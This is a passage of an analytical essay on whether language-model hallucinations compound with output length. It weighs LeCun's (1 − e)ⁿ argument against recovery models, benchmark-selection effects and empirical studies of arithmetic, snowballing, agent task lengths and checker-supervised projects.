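Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed comparing models with humans at the company's developer conference in May 2025. He said the result depended on the measure, but he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) also reports a similar claim at the VivaTech fair in Paris. There he defined hallucination as confidently saying something wrong, and cited tests in which Claude models had answered verifiable questions more accurately than people.

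This is weak support, because the article describes the tests as internal and gives no scores, questions or details of the people who took part. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a claim about confident error, because a person who answers "I don't know" in a quiz loses a point without hallucinating. Amodei's company sells the models, though he hedged the claim and, according to Business Today, made clear that hallucinations had not been eliminated. Shortly before, Anthropic's lawyers had apologized for a false citation that Claude produced in a court filing.

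Wei and colleagues provide a better-documented human error rate from a quality check on SimpleQA. They had a human annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. They reviewed these by hand and found that the grader was mistaken in 15 cases and that 28 came from defects in the questions. The annotator was at fault in the remaining 13, an error rate of 1.3%. Seven of those answers were incomplete, and six came from misreading the cited source.

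Comparing that figure with a model's score from memory would be unfair, since the annotator could look things up. The selection of questions also favors people. A question entered the test only if two annotators had independently given the same answer and at least one of four model replies was wrong. A fair comparison would use questions chosen without regard to who gets them right, give both sides the same access to sources, and let both abstain.

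It also matters which people the model is compared with. On expert-level questions such as those of Jackson and colleagues, a model may know far more than a typical adult, but the adult might make fewer false statements by admitting ignorance most of the time. A model could also do better than the average person and still need checking, because people with a medical question ask a doctor rather than an average person.

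### Three traps in the record

Most tests of hallucination contain questions that earlier models failed. SimpleQA's writers selected its questions using replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. *HalluScore* (2026), a test in Arabic, keeps only questions on which at least three of the models tried had hallucinated. The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) starts with the kinds of question that users often ask, but keeps only questions that none of five open-weight models answered correctly. Developers have good reason to choose hard questions, since a test that every model passes can't be used to rank models. But an error rate of 50% on such a test doesn't mean that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are false.

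Selecting questions that a model got wrong can also make newer models seem to have improved when they haven't. Suppose that an old and a new model each get 50 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, and that 30 of these are the same questions. On a test made from the old model's 50 failures, the old model has an error rate of 100% and the new one 60%, although both get 5% of ordinary questions wrong. Wei and colleagues considered a related problem, that their test might be hard only for OpenAI's models. They ran Anthropic's Claude models on it, and those also did poorly. This shows that the questions are hard for models in general, but not how often models fail on easier ones.

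Removing questions that have become too easy lowers models' scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to be hard for years become too easy within months. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut its AA-Omniscience test from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed questions that had become too easy ("saturated"), added new ones and corrected others, and warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change in the questions.

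Removing questions that every model got right changes some measures but not others. If a model has 60 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions, removing 30 such questions lowers its accuracy from 60% to 43%, raises its error rate from 20% to 29%, and lowers its net score from 40 to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because that measure doesn't count right answers. Adding harder questions can change the hallucination rate too, so a trend line that spans both versions of a test is unreliable on every measure.

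The choice of denominator can reverse which model has the higher hallucination rate. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems remember a patient's history, includes refusals in the denominator of its hallucination rate, while *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes them from the denominator of its main rate. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% of questions right and 19.6% wrong and did not attempt the rest, while GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. As a share of wrong answers and refusals combined, wrong answers are 21% for Haiku and 98% for GPT-4o. As a share of all answers given, they are 79% for Haiku and 61% for GPT-4o.

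## Does the argument from compounding errors go through?

LeCun's claim that nobody can make autoregressive models factual rests on one line of algebra. In the slides for his 2024 Harvard talk, LeCun draws a tree of every possible sequence of tokens, which branches at each token because the model could write any of many tokens next. Inside it is a much smaller tree of correct answers. At each token there is some chance e that the model takes a branch outside the smaller tree. If e is the same at every token, and a model that has left the smaller tree never gets back in, then an answer of n tokens is correct only if the model stays inside n times in a row:

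P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate per token, e, is 1%, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer only 0.004% of the time. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026), a researcher at Stanford, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1% and about every 700 when e is 0.1%. To get 1,000 tokens right 99% of the time, e would have to be about 0.001%, or one error in 100,000 tokens.

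### Exposure bias, an older form of the worry

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed to a mismatch between how a model learns and how it writes. In training it predicts each token from real text, but when it writes, it predicts from its own earlier output. An early mistake can therefore leave it continuing text unlike any it was trained on, which makes further mistakes more likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text. They worked at Facebook's AI research lab, which LeCun directed at the time.

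Both groups blamed how models were trained, and still had them write one token at a time. During training, Bengio and colleagues sometimes gave the model its own previous token instead of the real one, and did so more often as training went on. On image captions, this raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own tokens from the start lowered it to 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole passages and training rewards the better ones. Post-training now often works this way, so today's chatbots don't learn purely by imitating human text.

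Compounding errors may have been a smaller problem than they seemed. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared what a language model wrote after real Wikipedia text with what it wrote after its own text. If errors compounded, the advantage of starting from real text should have grown as the opening got longer. On five automatic scores, the difference stayed below 1% for openings of 20 to 60 words. Even after an opening of shuffled words, the model went back to writing fairly good sentences. But these scores measure how closely text resembles real prose, not whether it is true. After one string of random words, the model recovered but wrote that a politician had died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

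### Leaving the tree and coming back

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. But the argument does not need independence. We can define e as the chance of leaving the correct tree at a given token when the text so far has stayed inside it. The chances of staying inside then multiply exactly, just as token probabilities do for any passage. The argument then needs only that e does not shrink as the text goes on and that the model cannot return to the tree after leaving it.

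Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely than the formula predicts. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each earlier error raises the chance of the next, so the chance of failure grows by a fixed percentage per step. If it starts at 1% and grows by 1% a step, it reaches 2.7% at step 100. The paper doesn't fit this model to data, so the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

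Whether a model can recover from a mistake depends on which answers the correct tree includes. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, adds that this is wrong, and gives 102. If answers with a corrected slip count as correct, the 112 never took the model out of the tree, and e is smaller than the model's error rate. If they don't count, leaving the tree is permanent by definition, but the formula then gives the chance that the whole text is free of errors, not the chance that the final answer is right. LeCun told Fridman that the chance of a "nonsensical" answer rises exponentially with length, which is a much stronger claim than saying that long texts usually contain a mistake.

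The writer Gwern, commenting on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, argued that LeCun was wrong because models can recover from their mistakes. His proof was that "inner monologue works". A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text gets longer. Reasoning models now routinely correct their mistakes this way.

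A commenter called Razied defended LeCun, arguing that a model that learned by imitating people has seen few examples of its own kinds of mistake. In a chess game, it may write that the queen has been captured when it hasn't, continue as if that were true, and start making nonsensical moves. To teach it to recover, developers would need a collection of model errors and corrections many times larger than the internet. Razied expected grammar to stay correct at any length, because the internet is full of small mistakes followed by correct text, but expected more trouble with scientific papers, because their authors do their thinking in private. This is a good argument against pure imitation, but it is weaker against a model that has also trained on its own attempts.

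Razied also offered a version of the argument that doesn't use the formula. If a model's next-token probabilities differ at all from those of human text, the probability of a human writing the model's output, relative to typical human text of the same length, falls exponentially with length. The post's author accepted the mathematics but replied that improbable text can still make sense, as the work of a novelist with an unusual style does. Before the discussion ended, Razied had become "less and less convinced" that language models were doomed.

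### A model with repairs

Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on and off the correct path. A text on the path leaves it with chance e at each token, and a text off the path returns with chance r. In the long run departures and returns balance, so e times the share of tokens on the path equals r times the share off it. The share on the path is therefore

r / (e + r).

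With e = 1% and r = 10%, the share is 91%, whether for 1,000 tokens or 100,000. With r = 1% it is 50%, and with r = 0.1% it is 9%. The share falls toward zero, as in LeCun's formula, only when r is exactly zero.

A text that spends 91% of its length on the correct path still contains errors. Over 1,000 tokens it leaves the path about nine times, for ten tokens on average, and the chance that it never leaves is still 0.004%. A corrected mistake does no harm in a calculation, where only the last line counts, but a reader of a biography may remember any sentence. The model can also return to the path without correcting its error. If it gives a false birthplace and then an accurate list of books, the error hasn't spread, but the text still contains a hallucination.

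Models sometimes correct their own errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of models of widely different sizes as they solved mathematics problems. All of the models corrected some of the errors, including those whose developers had not advertised any training for self-correction, but all except the reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". In one run the model continued "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. In others it continued with the error and described him as the head of some other technology company.

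Models may catch planted errors more easily than their own. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when told it came from someone else but miss the same error in their own output. That suggests r could be low in ordinary use.

Some recent work still assumes that r is zero. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that a model cannot roll back an early error, which is true in that the model can add tokens but not delete them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which tries to show how output degrades with length, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is too pessimistic for a proof or a computer program. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. When Lean rejects a step,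 other software can go back and have the model try again.

The assumption is more reasonable for open-ended text. A wrong birthplace may not conflict with anything later in a biography, and a model that never learned the right one has nothing to correct it with. So r may be close to zero for many hallucinations. But a wrong birthplace doesn't necessarily make the next fact more likely to be wrong. If it doesn't, a ten-page biography will contain about ten times as many errors as a one-page biography, and its last page will be as reliable as its first. The chance of a flawless text would fall exponentially with length, as LeCun says, but the text wouldn't turn into nonsense.

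### Tokens that carry the risk

It is also implausible that e is the same for every token. Many tokens, such as commas and the second halves of familiar names, are nearly certain given the text before them. Most of the risk is in the tokens that determine a date, a name or a step in an argument. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens could be wrong, and each has a 1% chance of error, the whole text is correct 61% of the time.

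Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this idea into a two-rate model:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Here k is the number of key tokens, e₁ is their error rate, and e₂ is the much lower error rate of the rest. How the chance of success changes with length depends mainly on how k grows. If k stops growing at some point, and e₂ is negligible, so does the damage. If k rises by 50 with every tenfold increase in length, and e₁ is 1%, each tenfold increase multiplies the chance of success by 0.61, a far gentler decline than LeCun's. But if k is a fixed share a of the text, then

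(1 − e₁)ᵃⁿ = ((1 − e₁)ᵃ)ⁿ,

which is LeCun's formula again with a smaller e. The table compares these cases, with an error rate of 1% for every token at risk and none for the others.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, every token at risk | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| No errors, 5% of tokens at risk | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| No errors, 50 tokens at risk at any length | 61% | 61% | 61% |
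| Share of text on the correct path, every token at risk, r = 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Arbuzov and colleagues assume that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the length of the text, n, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. Their main evidence is a study that found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But a single percentage doesn't show that k grows more slowly than n, and they also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable. If the share is stable, k grows in proportion to n, and accuracy still decays exponentially with length.

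Another problem is that the study they rely on identified tokens that are easier to predict with a long stretch of earlier text, which doesn't measure the risk of a false statement. The answer to a one-line question about someone's birthday doesn't depend on distant text, but it is the kind of token that models get wrong.

The low error rate of ordinary tokens also matters. With k fixed at 50 and e₂ at only 0.01%, a text of 100,000 tokens would be correct 0.003% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by arguing that e₂ approaches zero as context accumulates. It would have to fall fast enough that the expected number of these errors stays bounded as the text grows.

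Arbuzov and colleagues also point to majority voting, in which a model answers a problem several times and the most common answer is used. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, which they consider incompatible with uniform errors. But a model that is right 40% of the time under LeCun's formula would also gain from voting if its wrong answers varied widely. Voting also doesn't help when the model lacks the fact, as they acknowledge. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, so a vote would not have found the right one.

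The researchers who proposed the two-rate model call it "a synthesis, not a derivation". They assembled it from other researchers' results and had found no single test that measured k and both error rates together. The model shows that exponential decay isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show that real language models avoid it.

In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) narrow the risk further, to a "hard" fraction of the key tokens. They say the size of this fraction can't be determined from existing data. They also argue that failures repeat. One catalog sorts the errors of 83 models into 17 categories, and in a programming test two error types account for 86% of failures. Developers could therefore find and fix the common failures one by one in a limited use such as contract review.

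A few error categories can still cover many causes, though. The programming language Python reports AssertionError, one of those two types, when a program's result fails a test, whatever the reason. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that the catalog grows slowly, rather than fitting a growth law to data. They also concede that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of hard decisions grows with the task. A long biography is such a task because each paragraph adds new facts.

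### How small e can get

Even if the formula is exactly right, a small enough e would make compounding errors harmless. In a draft, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) suggests that leading companies have used more data, computation and post-training to reduce e until the usable length, roughly 1/e tokens, exceeds what people need. His evidence is circumstantial. In 2022 a person had to supervise nearly every step a model took, and by 2026 models routinely carried out tasks of many steps, although the architecture had not fundamentally changed.

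Calling a length of 1/e tokens usable is generous, since the formula gives only a 37% chance of success at that length. Raising the chance to 99% would require e to be about a hundred times smaller. Razied objected that even halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of text a model can manage. But ten halvings would multiply the length by about a thousand, and nothing in the formula limits how many there can be.

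LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but in the posts that Scrapbox reproduces he says that token production remains "subject to exponential divergence". But an e above zero doesn't show that long answers will stay unreliable. That would require a lower limit on e, which the algebra doesn't supply.

### Short answers and unfamiliar questions

The argument depends on errors accumulating over a long answer, so it can't explain a false one-word answer. If each token has a 1% chance of error (e = 1%), a two-token answer should be right 98% of the time. But in 2024 GPT-4o got 61% of SimpleQA's short questions wrong. Its answers were too short for compounding to explain the errors. The model lacked the fact or couldn't retrieve it, and answered anyway.

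In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan produced another failure at the start of an answer. They trained models on maps in which several paths lead out from a central point, and asked for the path to a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model then just follows the path. The models did no better than chance at that step, choosing correctly about one time in five when there were five paths. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards, from the goal to the center, even models with no earlier training could solve the task. The usual form of training had let the models copy each later step from the one before without learning to plan the first. Software that checks for errors and backtracks can help a model that has learned the right steps and sometimes slips, but these models had never learned the first step.

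LeCun has a separate argument, about unfamiliar questions, that applies to answers of any length, including short ones. Fridman asked him whether training on mostly true text might draw a model toward the truth, and LeCun said no. He said developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too varied to cover. For example, a model may answer a question well in English but respond with complete nonsense once someone replaces a few of the words with their equivalents in another language. This argument comes closer than the one from compounding errors to the cause of most false answers from memory, which concern facts that the training text rarely mentions.

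The compounding argument is too broad in another way. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion noted that it applies equally to evolution and science, which also proceed through long series of fallible steps. They work because natural selection and experiment remove errors along the way. The argument is a good reason to check long work as it proceeds, but it doesn't show that the fault lies specifically in writing one token at a time.

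### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun wants a system that plans its answer before putting it into words. Its central component is an energy-based model, a network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns a single number, near zero if they fit together and larger if they don't. The system starts with a rough internal representation of an answer and adjusts it step by step to lower the number. A simple decoder then turns the result into text. LeCun told Fridman that this decoder could itself be autoregressive, so he objects less to writing an answer token by token than to choosing it token by token.

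For tasks that involve action, LeCun's slides add a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so the system can choose among them. In a later debate with the physicist Adam Brown, LeCun put more weight on the physical world, according to The Decoder. He granted that predicting tokens works for language, which has a finite number of words, but argued that it fails for reality.

Scoring a whole answer avoids committing to one token at a time, but Miranda points out that it makes probabilities much harder to compute. A language model turns its scores into probabilities by comparing all the tokens in its vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 of them, at each step. Doing the same for whole answers of 100 tokens would mean comparing about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences. LeCun's design avoids this by using scores that are not probabilities and by searching among internal representations instead of texts.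 He says current models can already imitate such a search by writing many answers and keeping the best, but he considers this very wasteful.

His design doesn't fully escape accumulating errors. Sawtell-Rickson observes that an imperfect world model also drifts further from reality with each step it predicts. The scoring network, too, has to recognize a true answer. LeCun told Fridman that it would learn from pairs of questions and correct answers, along with some method of giving worse scores to everything else. A private person's birthday would be as rare in those pairs as it is in the text that language models learn from. If the network gave a false date a good score, the system would state that date as fact.

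## Do errors in fact multiply as outputs grow longer?

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ predicts how fast accuracy falls as a task gets longer, so researchers can compare it with measurements. Most measurements come from arithmetic and puzzles, because a program can check every step. These results are better evidence about long calculations than about open-ended text such as biographies.

### Multiplication and puzzles

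*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models in early 2023 on problems that can be made larger, including multiplication and Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. With two four-digit numbers it was right only 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*. On the puzzle, GPT-4 was always right with two houses and two attributes per house, right 10% of the time with four of each, and never right with five of each.

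A fixed error rate per step can't explain GPT-4's fall from 59% accuracy on three-digit multiplication to 4% on four-digit multiplication, so each step must have become harder as the problem grew. Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If every product had the same chance of error, and one error spoiled the answer, 59% accuracy on the smaller problem would imply an error rate of 5.7% per product. Accuracy on the larger problem would then be 39%. An accuracy of 4% would require an error rate of 18% per product. If each digit of the answer counts as a step instead, the predicted accuracy is 49%, even further from 4%, because the answer grows only from about six digits to eight.

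Dziri and colleagues attribute the errors to models' unfamiliarity with the problems. They trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on. Those sizes included three digits by three, but it got only 2% of problems with four digits by three right, Quanta Magazine reports. Training on worked solutions produced the same pattern, and two much longer training runs, which together cost $90,000, didn't help.

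Dziri and colleagues also checked each step of the models' written working. Correct calculations on wrong inputs were usually more common than new mistakes, so errors did spread. But on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. LeCun's formula would have counted these answers as wrong. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized many of them.

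Dziri and colleagues also offer a proof that errors accumulate exponentially. Suppose a model repeatedly applies the same operation, errs with chance ε, and recovers from an error with chance at most c. Its chance of being right after many steps is then at most c/(c + ε). This is the same expression as Miranda's r/(e + r), and it is close to zero only if recovery is much rarer than error. They consider that assumption reasonable for tasks in which a wrong input seldom gives the right output by luck. They also note that the result holds for any highly accurate system performing such tasks, not only for autoregressive models.

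Later models could handle longer numbers. In October 2024, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled with four (University of Waterloo, *Q&A with the Experts*, 2024). Changes in training can matter more than size. University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a model that, after ordinary training, scored below 1% on multi-digit multiplication because it had not learned to store intermediate results. A method called implicit chain of thought raised its accuracy to 100%. In an addition experiment described in Quanta Magazine, researchers labeled each digit with its position. After training on 20-digit numbers, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with 3% without the labels.

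Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found a pattern that compounding alone doesn't explain. They had small open models multiply without writing out steps. The last digit of 592 × 392 requires only 2 × 2, yet two Llama 2 models produced it in only about 20% of samples. They reliably got the first digit, which depends on the whole calculation, probably by rounding both numbers. On five-digit by five-digit problems, the larger Llama model's average confidence in the correct last digit rose from 13% to 43% when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, which have no bearing on the last one. The averages cover only ten problems of each size, but they suggest that a model continues correct text more accurately than incorrect text, even when the right answer doesn't depend on that text.

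### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what happens after a model commits to a wrong answer. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. More than 95% of the replies began with "yes" or "no", followed by an explanation. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%.

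Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, after stating that 9677 isn't prime, GPT-4 wrote that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a new session, the researchers then asked about the claim alone, such as whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. Most of these false claims were therefore not due to missing knowledge. The model had to choose "yes" or "no" before writing any working, and then continued in a way that fitted the choice.

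This dependence makes a text with one error likely to contain a second, but the first error came in the first word of the answer, so length didn't cause it. Having the models reason before answering removed most of the errors. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the models made no mistakes about senators, and their error rates were at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Snowballing persisted in the remaining wrong answers, and about 95% of GPT-4's contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

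The design probably exaggerates the effect. All 500 questions in each set had the same correct answer, so a model that tended to answer "no" would get almost every question about primes wrong. It would also seem good at recognizing its false factors afterward, because "no" was also the correct answer to that check.

### Earlier mistakes in the conversation

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how a model's earlier errors affect later ones. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even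 if that total was already wrong.

All but the two smallest of the seven models in the first experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was right 99% of the time on every turn would have had a better than 50% chance of getting through 68. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so LeCun's formula would have been too optimistic if it had used the first turn's error rate.

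The fall in accuracy could have come from the length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had an effect on them, while very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect. Raising the share of errors lowered accuracy in large and small models alike. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, in which a model trained to continue text in the most likely way follows earlier mistakes with more mistakes.

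In reasoning mode, however, the Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards the right result instead of the most likely continuation, and because the software removes the model's earlier reasoning before each new turn. The written reasoning also didn't refer back to the earlier answers. For non-reasoning models, deleting the history reduced the problem, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve it.

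Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could carry out in one reply. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. Its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors followed LeCun's formula, it would err on about one step in 10,000.

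Success at adding numbers doesn't guarantee success on real work. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. They describe the effect as an observation about the models of the time, not a property of the architecture, and say further training might remove it. Errors also repeat across turns in HalluHard, a test of factual answers in conversation.

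### A formula with a threshold

If the error rate per step changes with length, some other curve should fit better than LeCun's. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive one from the way transformers work. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, decides at each token how much attention to give every earlier token. Raju and Netrapalli assume that small errors in this weighting add up as the text grows, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total passes a threshold. If the errors can point in q different directions and their typical size grows in proportion to the length c, accuracy is

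a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here r measures the noise per token, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The right-hand side is the chance that the accumulated error is still below the threshold. With q = 2 it reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case, with r = 0.0001, with a fixed error rate per token that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 |
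|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% | 0.01% |
| Threshold formula | Over 99.9% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% | 0.25% |

Under the threshold formula, short tasks have almost no errors, because choosing a definite token at each step removes small deviations. As tasks get longer, accuracy drops faster than a fixed error rate would predict. On very long tasks the decline slows again, and accuracy falls by a factor of about 2^q each time the length doubles. Under exponential decay, that factor would grow with each doubling.

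Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning switched on. They used about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including reversing a list, multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks between pegs. The formula fitted most results closely, and they report that LeCun's did not fit well. However, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switched methods depending on the length of the numbers. The formula fitted when they told the model to use one particular method.

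A good fit doesn't confirm the mechanism. The formula has two adjustable numbers for each combination of model and task, compared with one in LeCun's. Raju and Netrapalli also tried a version in which errors grow with the square root of the length, as unrelated errors would, and it fitted equally well on average. They prefer the version above because its values of q are small enough to interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens.

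The practical evidence for their account is better. If models make errors because they attend to irrelevant tokens, labeling the relevant ones should help. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat each number as a polynomial, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

Arbuzov and colleagues point to tests in which accuracy declines gently with length or holds steady up to a threshold. They also re-examined the studies most often cited as evidence of steep decay, including one by Dziri and colleagues. They argue that accuracy in those studies falls with features of the task, such as the number of facts to combine, rather than with the number of tokens itself.

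### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For each model, it estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that on software tasks this length was doubling about every seven months.

Such growth doesn't require a large improvement at each step, since even under LeCun's formula, halving the error rate doubles the length a model can manage. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

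The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), argued that a constant hazard describes METR's results fairly well, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the work takes a human. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the length at which it succeeds half the time. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It implies that an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

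The hazard can be constant within a task and still fall quickly from one model to the next, since each doubling of T halves it. METR itself fits an S-shaped curve, on which success rates fall more slowly on very long tasks than Ord's formula predicts. Both the curve and the formula describe averages over tasks of mixed difficulty, and a task that takes a human an hour may take a model a few hundred tokens or many thousands. METR's results therefore support the idea that longer tasks offer more chances to fail, but they don't show whether each token carries a fixed risk.

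An agent's chance of success also depends on how people organize the work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh call that contained the current position. At every step they sampled answers until one led the others by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

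Arithmetic shows why voting works. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If an answer is accepted once it leads by k votes, the odds of accepting the wrong one are 1 to 99ᵏ. With a single vote per step, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%, while the number of votes per step rises only slightly.

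Voting on each step works much better than voting on the final answer, because it removes errors before the next step builds on them. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their addition task, it only marginally increased the length that models could manage. But step-by-step voting works only if the task can be divided into small steps and the model usually gets each one right.

### Work under an external checker

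In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a similar project in software. Claude, supervised by one engineer, took 11 days to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of code into Rust.

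Neither project could have succeeded if any early mistake had ruined everything after it. They succeeded because the checker caught mistakes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the agents could then try again. Suppose a task has 10,000 steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of a flawless result is practically zero. With a perfect checker and unlimited retries, it finishes without errors after about 11,100 attempts at individual steps, and the number of attempts grows in proportion to the task's length.

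The number of errors left then depends on how many the checker misses. If it misses one in a hundred, about 11 remain in the finished 10,000 steps. A proof checker misses almost nothing, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Checks on software are weaker, since a compiler accepts code that follows the rules of the language but does the wrong thing, and tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A biography has no comparable checker. Another source can confirm a birthplace, but only if the source exists and is right. These projects refute the claim that autoregressive models can't produce very long correct work, but they don't show that such models have stopped making false statements when nothing checks them.

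### Do other kinds of language model hallucinate less?

If writing one token at a time were the root cause of hallucination, models that write differently should hallucinate less when size and training data are equal. The main alternative in use is the diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. In each round, it can use the text on both sides of a blank.

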